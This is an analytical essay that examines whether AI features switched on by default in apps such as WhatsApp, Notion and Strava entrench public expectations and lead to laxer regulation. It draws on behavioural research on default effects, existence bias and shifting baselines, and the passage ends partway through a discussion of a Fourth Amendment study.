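# How AI features switched on by default affect public expectations and later regulation

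## What does it mean to say that early deployment sets later rules?

A default-on feature runs unless the user turns it off, and some can't be turned off. For example, the search bar in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, used to find contacts and old conversations, but after an update it also led people to Meta's AI assistant, whether or not they wanted it. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) presents 90 examples of recent AI-related changes in 53 apps and programs, collected over four months. The examples came from the researchers' own devices, friends and colleagues, and an open call on the social network Mastodon, so they are good evidence of what companies do but not of how often they do it.

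Changes like these reach millions of people before any legislature has considered them. The lock-in hypothesis is the claim that this early deployment makes later rules more permissive than they would otherwise have been. A lax rule that follows a popular product is weak evidence for this claim, because the same legislature might have written the same rule for a product nobody used.

### The chain, and where it could break

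The hypothesis has three causal steps. First, switching a feature on by default leads more people to use it than would have chosen it. Second, using the feature changes what people expect of similar products. Third, lawmakers, regulators and courts use those expectations, or the installed base (the products and users already in place), as the baseline for judging what is acceptable.

Any of these links can fail. If people switch the feature off, ignore it, or would have adopted it anyway, the default has caused no extra use. Usage figures can hide this. Beignon and colleagues found that pressing the space bar in Notion, an app for notes and databases, opened the AI assistant, so a count of activations would include many accidental ones. The step from use to expectation fails if people keep using a feature but still object to it. The step from expectation to rule fails if officials apply a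 standard that doesn't change with custom, or if they are willing to make a company withdraw something that millions of people already have.

Early deployment can shape later rules in two ways, which call for different evidence. The public may come to think a practice normal, and the law may follow. Or the legislature may exempt whatever is already on the market because other firms have built on the feature, customers have paid for it, and withdrawal would be expensive. Public opinion would hardly matter in that case. A survey showing that most people still resent default-on AI would therefore count heavily against the first explanation but not the second.

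### Four kinds of default

How much a default can influence people depends on what the company has pre-set. The mildest case is a feature with an off switch. Notion put an "AI summary" field into every new database. Users could dismiss it, although the menu offered "ignore" for this field and "delete" for all the others. Someone who leaves such a field alone has had the chance to refuse it, so continued use is some evidence of acceptance, though weak.

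When users cannot turn an AI feature off, high exposure to it follows from the design and is hardly evidence of public acceptance. Strava, an app for recording exercise, introduced AI comments on people's activities with no way to turn them off. Snapchat pinned its assistant above every other conversation, and users could not remove it.

Companies also bundle AI into plans that people already pay for. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that the price of its Microsoft 365 office software would rise by 30% for family subscriptions and 43% for personal ones. Beignon and colleagues treat this as a case of a company using AI features as an excuse to raise fees. Subscribers pay for the assistant even if they ignore it, so revenue grows whether or not use does. As that revenue grows, so does the cost to the company of any later rule that would make it separate the AI from the plan.

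The remaining kind of default is permission to train AI models on user data. On X, the social network, withdrawing that permission took five steps. This kind of default gives people no feature to use, and many will never learn that the setting exists, so they have no experience that could form new expectations. If it shapes later rules, it must do so mainly through the installed base, meaning the models that companies have already trained and the businesses that depend on them.

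### Two senses of "expect"

A predictive expectation is a belief about what will happen, while a normative expectation is a belief about what ought to happen or what one is entitled to. The two can easily conflict. For example, a person may be quite sure that a social network will train a model on her photographs and equally sure that it has no right to. Repeated exposure to a practice will almost inevitably teach people to predict it, but it may not teach them to approve of it. For lock-in to work through public opinion, either people must come to approve of the practice or someone in authority must mistake their prediction for approval.

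In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog describes both changes of mind, using terms from Evan Selinger and Judy Rhee. "Unexceptional habituation" is the process by which people stop noticing a surveillance system because it is everywhere. "Favorably disposed normalization" is the further process by which they come to think it acceptable or even good, partly because people take moral cues from what others routinely do. Hartzog holds that habituation often leads to normalization, but how often it does is an empirical question.

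Analysts can also make this mistake. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes how they read patterns of use as evidence of what users prefer, or of what is normal, when the patterns may result from the conditions under which people met the system. The same circular reasoning can support a restriction as well as a permission. In the paper's example, which runs in the opposite direction from WhatsApp's search bar, critics call a way of engaging with AI abnormal, designers obstruct it, and its absence then serves as proof that it was never warranted.

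### Why timing matters

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". By then the technology is often part of "the whole economics and social fabric", according to a passage reproduced in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

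Default-on release shortens the interval between the two stages. A technology that people must buy, install and learn spreads over years, and its early adopters discover some of the faults while everyone else can still decline. Beignon and colleagues point out that a company running its software from its own servers can change the interface for all its users overnight. That leaves no users on the old version who might have served as a comparison.

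But a company that can switch on an AI feature overnight can usually switch it off just as quickly, so in the narrow sense default-on AI is among the easiest technologies to reverse. The things that form around the software are harder to reverse, including habits, contracts, prices, other firms' plans, and models trained on data that people never knowingly gave. On that view, the Notion field is barely entrenched, while the training permission is entrenched from the first training run.

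Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several options open, preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and managing entrenchment as it develops. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Asking users to opt in would be a modest remedy of this sort, since it slows the growth of dependence and leaves some people outside the experiment.

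### Lock-in

Hartzog describes lock-in as a repeating "technology normalization cycle". A company announces a tool that many people find creepy. Critics protest, the company reassures them, and people feel a little uncomfortable when they first encounter the tool, but the company carries on. Lawmakers perhaps add procedural hurdles such as impact assessments, most holdouts eventually give in, and the cycle repeats with the next tool, starting from what people now accept. The legal half of the argument is that American privacy law relies on people's expectations, so nothing in it stops protection from weakening when those expectations fall. Hartzog writes that without better rules, "the law will allow anything that people can be conditioned to ..." He developed this half of the argument with Selinger and Johanna Gunawan under the name "privacy nicks".

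He concedes that acclimatisation does not prove harm, since people have come to love some things they once found creepy, such as Facebook's News Feed, caller ID and turn-by-turn directions. But he argues that it does not prove harmlessness either, and that it works largely through unconscious processes, which deprive the public of the chance to deliberate before a tool is entrenched. This seems right, but the essay relies on examples, mostly of surveillance, and does not measure whether regulators end up laxer than they would otherwise have been.

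In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School describes a cycle of four stages: incursion, habituation, adaptation and redirection. Her main example is Google's Street View, where the incursion was sending camera cars down public roads from 2007 without asking anyone's permission. In 2009 residents of the English village of Broughton blocked a car, and in 2010 German officials revealed that the cars had also been gathering personal data from private Wi-Fi networks.

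In the habituation stage, people kept using Street View while the authorities investigated. The US Federal Communications Commission took until 2012 to finish its inquiry and fined Google $25,000 for obstructing it. In 2013, Google settled with 38 state attorneys general for $7 million. In the adaptation stage, the company made concessions by lowering its cameras in Japan and letting Germans ask for their homes to be blurred, which nearly 250,000 households did. In the redirection stage, it put the imagery to new uses in its detailed maps.

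Two features of this history complicate its use as evidence for lock-in. First, Zuboff writes that Google escaped serious consequences in the United States because there was too little relevant law, and expressly not because society agreed with what it had done. Her explanation is mainly about slow institutions, with only a small role for changed expectations. Second, her scheme is very hard to refute because it treats a company's retreats as stages of its advance. Google withdrew Glass, its camera-equipped spectacles, in 2015 after ridicule and bans, then brought them back for workplaces in 2017. Zuboff counts the withdrawal as adaptation and the return as redirection. Yet some of Google's retreats were substantial. It stopped updating its German imagery in 2011, and in Switzerland, after a ban and a court ruling, Street View was still confined to outdoor tourist sites in 2016.

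Neither Hartzog nor Zuboff thinks the outcome is inevitable. Hartzog expects the cycle to run "unless lawmakers intervene", and *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) describes the business model as something democracies can constrain or even outlaw.

### Learning

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the fullest case that releasing AI early leads to better rules. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AI systems "generally smarter than humans"), argues that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place. People could then "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low." This responds to Collingridge by proposing that, since nobody can foresee the effects, developers release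 weak versions early to discover them.

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, explains the policy's underlying assumption that AI improves in small steps. If it does, developers learn something from each system about the next, and deployment helps safety. If a dangerous capability arrives in one jump, lessons from earlier systems may not apply, and caution beforehand matters more. The document also allows for holding back when the risks outweigh the benefits, for example by limiting a model to trusted users.

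OpenAI's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, calls the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, "a misplaced worry" that nonetheless led it to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already disputed this account. He said, in remarks reported by Fortune (2025), that the GPT-2 release was itself incremental, with lessons shared at each step. If Brundage is right, iterative deployment began as a form of caution and gives no particular support to releasing things widely and fast.

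The argument for gradual release gives even less support to switching AI features on for everybody, because a company can release gradually without doing so. It can put out a slightly stronger assistant every few months and ask users each time whether they want it. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI itself expected its products' default settings to be "quite constrained", with users free to loosen them. A company also learns far more about what people want from a feature they chose than from one they could not remove.

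OpenAI's recent positions partly fit the learning account. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed the company to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Experience with deployed systems may well have contributed to these positions. But both documents concern the most capable models, not whether a messaging app may ship with its assistant turned on. Between the two, in October, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them, as Revell (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. Someone who believes in lock-in would reply that this argument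 becomes more persuasive as more people enjoy the benefits.

### Backlash

The idea that imposing AI features provokes stricter rules has no single theorist comparable to Hartzog or Zuboff. Critics of default-on AI hope for this pattern, and companies have reason to fear it. Beignon and colleagues come nearest to stating it when they propose that regulators use existing work on deceptive design, and laws such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, against the forced adoption of AI features. The mechanism would be visibility, because a change that appears on everyone's screen in the same week gives strangers a common grievance and officials a specific product to investigate. By July 2026, Meta's paused image tool for Instagram had people asking whether AI features should be opt-in, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026). The German opt-outs from Street View and the Swiss court's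 conditions on it are older examples that could support the same idea.

### What each account predicts

If lock-in is correct, places and products with heavy early deployment should end up with looser rules than comparable ones without it. Objections should fade as use grows, and any new rules should be procedural or spare what is already on the market. If the learning account is correct, rules should tighten in some places and relax in others, depending on the harms and benefits that use reveals, so the account gives no general forecast about strictness. Rules written after deployment should also fit the problem better than rules written before it. If there is a backlash, heavily imposed features should end up under stricter rules than similar features that companies introduced quietly or by invitation.

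The accounts differ most over the training permission. Beignon and colleagues noticed that companies display AI features prominently and make the data settings harder to find. If visibility drives regulation, the buttons should face strict rules and the hidden permission should largely escape them, even though the permission is harder to undo. If regulators learn from experience, what they discover about the use of personal data should matter more than where the setting was.

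A single case is seldom enough to show which interpretation is right. The blurring of German houses on Street View can be read as a token concession that allowed the service to continue, as a sensible remedy that nobody could have designed before Google's cars started taking pictures, or as part of a public revolt that ended with Google no longer updating its pictures. Choosing among these readings requires knowing what German rules would have looked like if Google had asked first.

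## How much does a pre-set option change what people do?

The effect of defaults on use is easier to test than their effect on public expectations or regulation. A researcher can show one group a choice with an option already selected and another group the same choice with it unselected, then compare the share of each group that ends up with the option. The difference is the default effect. Researchers have measured it for pensions, organ donation, insurance and mailing lists. None of these is an AI feature, but the studies show how large the effect can be and how much it varies.

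*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) introduced the related idea of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present state because it is the present state. In the study, 486 students answered a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions, including how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose among four investments in a neutral version of the question, while others read that much of the money was already in one of them. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% when much of the inheritance was already in municipal bonds and 21% when it was in another investment.

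Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the questions and fitted two lines. If a share N of people choose an option under neutral conditions, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N choose it when another option is. By this formula, unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 80% of people would choose under neutral conditions rises only to about 83%, while one that 10% would choose rises to about 25%.

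They also warned that inertia alone is not evidence of bias, since people may keep something because they like it. To separate the two, they compared long-standing members of Harvard University's health plans with new employees, who had no existing plan to stick to. Among people aged 52 to 61, half of those who enrolled before 1980 were in the old Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with about a quarter of recent arrivals. In the youngest group, the figures were 27% and 6%. An earlier study found that only about 3% of employees switched plans in a year. Some long-standing members will have had good reasons to stay, such as a doctor they trusted, but the gap is large at every age.

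### Effort, advice and loss

Researchers usually give three explanations for the default effect, the simplest of which is effort. To change a setting, people must realise there is a choice, find the control and work out what it does. Many put this off, especially when the decision is complicated. If effort is the whole explanation, the fact that people keep a feature shows only that they didn't dislike it enough to look for the control.

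People may also take the default as advice. The best evidence comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), a study of a large American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically and putting their money into a low-risk money market fund. Longer-serving employees still had to sign up and pick their own funds, but those who signed up after the change were much more likely to pick the money market fund than those who had signed up before it. They most likely took the default for new staff as a recommendation. Laziness can't explain the difference, since both groups had to choose a fund themselves.

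The remaining explanation is loss aversion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and people count gains and losses from the default. Someone enrolled in a pension sees leaving as giving up retirement income, while someone outside it sees joining as giving up pay. Loss aversion is probably not the full explanation, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in questions that did not mention gains or losses, such as the choice of a car's colour.

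Loss aversion could lead users either to reject a newly imposed AI feature or to keep it. If an assistant replaces a search bar, users may at first feel the loss of the search bar. A year later, when the assistant is an established part of the product, removing it may feel like the loss. The effort of switching the assistant off, however, helps the company from the first day because it makes users more likely to leave the assistant on.

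### Pensions, organs and mailing lists

Madrian and Shea studied a company that changed how staff joined its 401(k) plan, a type of workplace pension. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up themselves. From then on, the company enrolled new staff at 3% of pay unless they declined. The researchers compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, looking at each group when its members had been in the job for three to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The company had abolished a one-year waiting period at the same time, but a separate comparison suggested that this made almost no difference.

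The default also affected how much people saved. Of the staff hired under automatic enrolment, 61% were contributing exactly 3% of pay, all of it to the money market fund, compared with only about 1% of earlier employees. Some of the 61% would otherwise have saved nothing, but others would have saved more. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees were contributing 3% but would have joined at a different rate without the default.

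The effect weakened with time. Among automatically enrolled participants, the share still at the exact default fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. So people slowly move away from a setting that doesn't suit them.

In the best-known experiment on defaults, published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to be a donor and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took a mouse click, so physical effort can explain little of the gap. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that at most 28% of people were registered donors in the four opt-in countries they examined, while at least 86% counted as donors in the opt-out countries.

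*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports the experiment closest to the data settings of an AI product. The researchers asked 277 members of an online panel for permission to contact them about more health surveys. When an empty box was marked "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2% agreed by ticking it. When the empty box was marked "Do NOT notify me", 96.3% agreed by leaving it empty. The two questions differed in wording as well as default. When the researchers ticked the boxes in advance, which reversed the defaults, agreement was around 70% under both wordings. They suggest that a visible tick alerts some people that they are making a decision.

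A second experiment, with 235 people, separated wording from default and added a version in which nothing was selected and people had to answer. Under the positive wording, 59.9% agreed when "no" was pre-selected, 89.2% when "yes" was, and 88.5% when neither was. Because people who had to choose agreed almost as often as those with "yes" pre-selected, the 59.9% figure would have been the more misleading guide to what these people wanted. Johnson and colleagues cautioned against reading a "true" preference into this, since people who volunteer for surveys tend to welcome more surveys.

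Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated both studies with 1,920 Americans, having registered their plans in advance. The organ donation result held up. In the survey study, the wording of the question changed people's answers, but the default had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where a notice about another survey can be an offer of paid work. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found that the bias weakens as preferences get stronger, and these participants may have known what they wanted. This failure to replicate is a reason not to assume that every pre-ticked box will double consent.

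### Is there a typical effect?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 58 default studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to a summary by Columbia Business School, where three of the four researchers worked. For a choice between two options, that is roughly the difference between 37% and 63% of people choosing something. This is a big effect for such a small change, though only about half the gap that Madrian and Shea found.

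Results vary so much between studies that the average effect is a poor guide to any one case. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that the meta-analysis had an I² of 98%, meaning that nearly all the variation in its results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, which is mildly encouraging for applying the research to software. However, an effect size from pensions is not a reliable estimate for a messaging app.

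Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general, meaning changes to how choices are presented that leave the options alone. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects in a meta-analysis and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied that this average was inflated because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. They averaged the estimates from several statistical models of how results go missing, which cut the figure to 0.04. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging* (2026), Szászi and colleagues used a different correction and got about zero.

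The methodology blog Data Colada argued that averaging the effects of very different interventions makes little sense, with or without a correction. In a rejoinder on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues noted that other commentators had raised the same problem as soon as the letters appeared.

Data Colada's objection matters most here, because an average near zero across hundreds of assorted nudges is compatible with a few of them having very large effects. Automatic enrolment is clearly one of those few. Madrian and Shea worked from the company's own records, and the jump from 37% to 86% is far too big to be due to chance. Publication bias is a better reason to doubt other claims of large effects than to doubt this one. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who found larger effects in published studies than in trials run by American "nudge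 units", the teams that apply this research for governments. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) also found no remaining effect after correcting for publication bias in that field. A company or critic who predicts the effect of a new AI default from the most famous examples will probably overestimate it.

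### Where large effects shrink

Even a large default effect may do little for the outcome people care about. Automatic enrolment is meant to leave people with more money in retirement, which requires them to stay in the plan, remain with the employer long enough to keep its contributions, and leave their savings alone when they change jobs. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed these steps in nine workplace plans. Employees often left before they had full rights to the employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left.

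After adjustments, Choi and colleagues estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Automatic escalation, which increases people's contributions on a set schedule unless they object, added another 0.3%. Only 40% of those with escalation as their default accepted the first increase. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that at firms that introduced both features together, the estimated gain fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% when the researchers replaced optimistic assumptions with employees' actual behaviour. Before these estimates appeared, Congress had made automatic enrolment compulsory for most new 401(k) plans in the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022, as NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* notes.

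In organ donation, the effect shrinks even more between registered consent and actual donation. Johnson and Goldstein found a gap of nearly 60 percentage points in registered consent between opt-in and opt-out countries, but estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of actual donors by only about 16%. Comparisons between countries are also weak evidence, because countries differ in many ways besides their donor laws. In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) instead studied countries before and after they switched systems.

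Donation rates did not rise in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales after they switched to opt-out organ donation. The Max Planck Society, whose researchers did the study, reports that the long-term trend did not change either. If anything, donations fell slightly, by 2.6%, according to The Medical Republic's *Opt-out organ donation isn't enough to boost supply*. The article adds that the study was limited because more than 30 other countries with opt-out policies lacked reliable data. A more hopeful review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), concludes that presumed consent can help but is one factor among many, and stresses investment in the hospital systems that collect and transplant organs. These findings can be reconciled, because a default can register people as donors immediately, but a transplant still needs a family that doesn't object and a hospital that is ready.

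A default generally has its full effect on whatever happens automatically, and less on anything that needs further action. An AI assistant added to a search bar reaches everyone who uses the bar, but they will come to rely on it only if they type something, find the answer helpful and come back. Many won't, so far more people will be able to see the assistant than will rely on it. Permission to train on personal data requires nothing further from the user, so if 97% of people leave the setting on, the company can train on the data of 97% of people. The effect of a default should therefore last longest for the settings that users notice least.

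### Why high usage does not show approval

Suppose a company tests an AI feature by randomly assigning users to two groups. In the first group, the feature starts switched off, and 20% turn it on. In the second, it starts switched on, and 97% keep it. The default effect is the difference, 77 percentage points. Of every 100 users in the second group, 3 turn the feature off, 20 would have turned it on themselves, and 77 have it only because the company switched it on. Those 77 are about four-fifths of the 97 who have the feature.

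Assume for simplicity that people keep a default only because changing it takes effort. A person will then turn the feature on only if she wants it enough to justify the effort, and turn it off only if she dislikes it enough to justify the effort. The 77 are the people who feel less strongly than that and keep whatever the company chose. They could all be mildly pleased, all be mildly annoyed, or be any mixture of the two, so approval among the whole group could be anywhere from 20% to 97% with the same usage figure.

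The company also has some control over c. If it moves the off switch three menus deeper, fewer people will reach it, and the 97% may become 99% without anyone liking the feature more. A single control for all AI features, like the one in the Firefox browser, has the opposite effect. Where there is no off switch, as with Strava's AI comments, the figure is 100% by design.

The other two mechanisms make the figure even harder to interpret because they change v itself. If people keep a feature because they assume the company knows best, their use reflects trust in the company more than a judgement of the feature. If they keep it because they would now feel its loss, their approval is real, but a regulator who treats that approval as a reason to permit the default is relying on something the default helped to create.

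The 20% who opted in are no better a measure of approval than the 97% who stayed, because many people never get round to turning on things they would enjoy. In the survey experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the high participation rate under the opt-out default was close to the rate when people had to answer, but the researchers could only learn this by including a version without a default. Apple's tracking prompt is a similar test outside the laboratory, since iPhone users must answer it before an app may track them.

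Madrian and Shea make the best case for treating people's staying with a default as evidence of what they want. Leaving the pension plan was easy and staying in it reduced people's take-home pay, yet nearly all those who opted out did so in the first month, and participation then held steady at around 85%. Before enrolment became automatic, employees had also joined in growing numbers the longer they worked there. Madrian and Shea concluded that most of the new participants wanted to save and would merely have put off joining under the old system. This is persuasive, but it depends on knowing what people did when they had to opt in. A company that switches an AI feature on for everybody at once has no such record. Most of the new staff in the pension plan were also contributing 3% of their pay to a money market fund, a combination hardly anyone had chosen when they had to choose for themselves.

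## Do people come to accept what they live with?

Most people leave a pre-set feature on, but public opinion contributes to lock-in only if living with the feature also changes what people think companies are entitled to do. Psychologists have good evidence that people judge something more favorably once it exists. It is less clear how long this change lasts, or whether it has happened with AI.

### From "is" to "ought"

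In 2009, the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall described existence bias, the habit of treating something's existence as evidence that it is good. *Status Quo Institution Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their results. People rated an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative. Imagining an event made people think it was more likely, and the more likely they thought it was, the better they rated it. People also found a form more attractive when the researchers described it as common. Existence bias goes further than the status quo bias that Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured, which concerns what people choose. Someone can keep an old health plan for years without thinking it is good, whereas existence bias affects whether they think it is good.

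Age adds to the effect. *Longer is Better?*, a University of Arkansas paper, describes five studies by the same researchers in which people rated a policy, a medical practice, a painting or a consumer product more highly the longer it was said to have existed. A company that releases a feature years before the legislature debates it might therefore gain a little goodwill just because the feature has been around that long.

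The bias may come partly from how people explain what they see. *Perceiving the status quo* (2016), from the University of Illinois, reports five experiments by Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian, three with adults and two with children aged four to seven. People who explained things by the things' inherent traits rather than by context were more likely to assume that the patterns around them were good. If this carries over to software, someone who thinks an assistant is in the search bar because it naturally belongs there will approve of it more readily than someone who thinks the company put it there to meet sales targets.

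People also demand more justification for a proposed change than for the existing arrangement. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen, 2024) pooled seven sets of results from 535 people and found a gap of 0.69 standard deviations, about the size of the average default effect. Participants looked for information mainly to scrutinise the alternative, and hardly tended to look for evidence that confirmed their existing view. Once a company has switched an AI feature on, a rule requiring opt-in becomes the proposed change, so supporters of the rule face the higher standard that previously applied to the feature.

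According to *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016), how strongly people favour what already exists depends on how much they resist change, and a reanalysis of earlier data found that the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. This complicates the prediction for AI, because the people most inclined to defend whatever exists may also be the ones who most dislike a new AI feature.

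### What counts as normal

The word "normal" can make a common practice sound like an acceptable one. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2016), asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. Some participants guessed the average, others gave the ideal, and the rest said what was normal. The mean answers for television were 4 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3 for the normal amount. For phone checks per day, they were 45, 13 and 37. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about seven expected by chance. The average influenced judgments of what was normal roughly twice as much as the ideal did.

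To test whether what is typical and what is best both affect what people consider normal, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar". They showed 302 people 100 stagnars of different lengths, each for one second and with a grade for how well it worked. Some people saw mostly long stagnars and others mostly short ones, and the length that earned the best grade also varied between people. Both the typical length and the best length affected what people later called a normal stagnar.

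As an AI feature spreads, people should come to think it more normal even if nobody's view of the ideal has changed. A survey in which most people called AI search summaries "normal" would mainly show that the summaries were common. What people think normal can also be far from what they approve of. In the phone figures, people thought it normal to check a phone nearly three times as often as they thought ideal. Bear and Knobe suggest that ideas of normality may in turn shape moral views, which would lead people from seeing that something is common to thinking it right, but their experiments did not test this.

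### Before and after a change

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin surveyed people just before and just after real changes took effect. The first was San Francisco's 2014 ban on plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents beforehand and 50 the following week, and the later group viewed the ban more favourably. The two groups were small and made up of different people, so this study is weak evidence on its own.

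The next study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, concerned Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places, then answered again shortly before or shortly after the law took effect. The 127 who answered again beforehand gave much the same estimates, while the 121 who answered afterwards said they had smoked there less than they first estimated. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories to make the law feel like less of a loss. That is plausible, but the study measured what smokers said about their past, not what they thought of the ban.

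In the largest study, Laurin registered the design in advance and followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days afterwards, nearly twice as many participants became more positive about Trump as became more negative. The shift appeared even among people who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration. It seemed to happen because the presidency felt more real to participants.

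Laurin's earlier research found that people rationalise what they feel stuck with. By that logic, people should come to accept an AI feature faster if they can't turn it off, which would make a backlash against imposed features less likely. Laurin also concludes that polls taken before a change overstate the opposition that will remain after it. But these studies covered only the first days after each change, so they cannot show whether the improvement in attitudes lasted.

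### The same effect helps regulators

Two of Laurin's three changes were regulations, and people became more comfortable with them too. The evidence that this happens over longer periods is fairly good but uneven. *Evaluating a tobacco-free university policy* surveyed university staff in Lebanon before a campus smoking ban and again a year after it began. Support among smokers rose from 66% to 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of smokers who wanted exceptions to the ban fell from 79% to 59%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, a systematic review, found that intrusive policies start out less popular but gain acceptance with time. The studies it covered differed too much for it to calculate an average effect.

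Stockholm tried a congestion charge for the first seven months of 2006. Support rose during the trial, and in September the city's voters narrowly chose to keep the charge. Rationalisation may have played a part, but drivers could also see that traffic had fallen, so some may have learned that the charge worked. The timing of a change in opinion helps to separate these explanations. Laurin's participants changed their views within days, before they could have learned much, while support that grows over months as the benefits appear looks more like learning.

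The size of the shift also depends on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, while the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage moved attitudes less. It predicted that New York's motorists would become at least slightly more positive about their city's congestion charge.

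Existence bias favors whatever is already in place, so it can't by itself explain why rules would end up lax. If a legislature had required AI features to be opt-in from the start, the same bias would now make people more likely to support that requirement. The bias helps whoever acts first, and with default-on AI that is nearly always the company.

### Shifting baselines

Public standards can also fall without anyone changing their mind. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which scientists judged fish stocks against the levels that were normal when their own careers began. Each generation started from a lower level than the last, so the decline each one saw seemed modest even though the total decline was disastrous.

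In *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply the idea to surveillance. They imagine a fish population that falls by 80% in each of three generations. Each generation would see the same proportional drop, but by the end less than 1% of the fish would be left. They argue that expectations of privacy have fallen in a similar way, as each generation gets used to the privacy of its youth.

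Schneier and Raghavan use Microsoft as their AI example. The company announced that it had caught state-backed hackers using its generative AI tools, and they inferred that it must have been monitoring its users. Some people objected to the word "spying" because everyone expects a cloud company to monitor what its customers do. Schneier and Raghavan see this objection as an example of the shifted baseline, since people were treating the fact that they expected monitoring as a reason not to complain about it.

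They propose that regulators copy fisheries scientists, who stopped comparing each decade with the one before and began asking what a healthy ocean would look like. Regulators would decide what a healthy technological environment requires and hold companies to that. This is sensible, but it is harder to do for privacy than for fish, because people disagree more about how much privacy is healthy than about whether a fish stock has collapsed.

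The essay does not measure privacy expectations, so it illustrates a mechanism without showing how strong it is. The mechanism is also slow. If baselines shift by generation, the effect of today's defaults will appear mainly in people who are now children, because most people who use AI features in 2026 remember phones and search engines without them.

### A ruling that hardly moved expectations

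*The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), by the law professors Kugler and Strahilevitz, provides the best evidence that expectations don't shift easily. American constitutional law protects people from police searches that violate their "reasonable expectation of privacy". Many judges and scholars have worried that this is circular, because people may expect whatever privacy the courts have told them they have. Kugler and Strahilevitz realised that nobody had checked whether changing the law changes what people expect.

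The researchers used Riley v. California, in which the Supreme Court ruled on 25 June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. It was close to an ideal test because the ruling was clear, surprising and unanimous, and two of the three main television networks led their evening news with it. The researchers surveyed separate samples of Americans at four points in time about a range of phone searches that police might carry out on an arrested person. Among other things, they asked whether the person would reasonably expect the search and whether the Constitution allowed it without a warrant.

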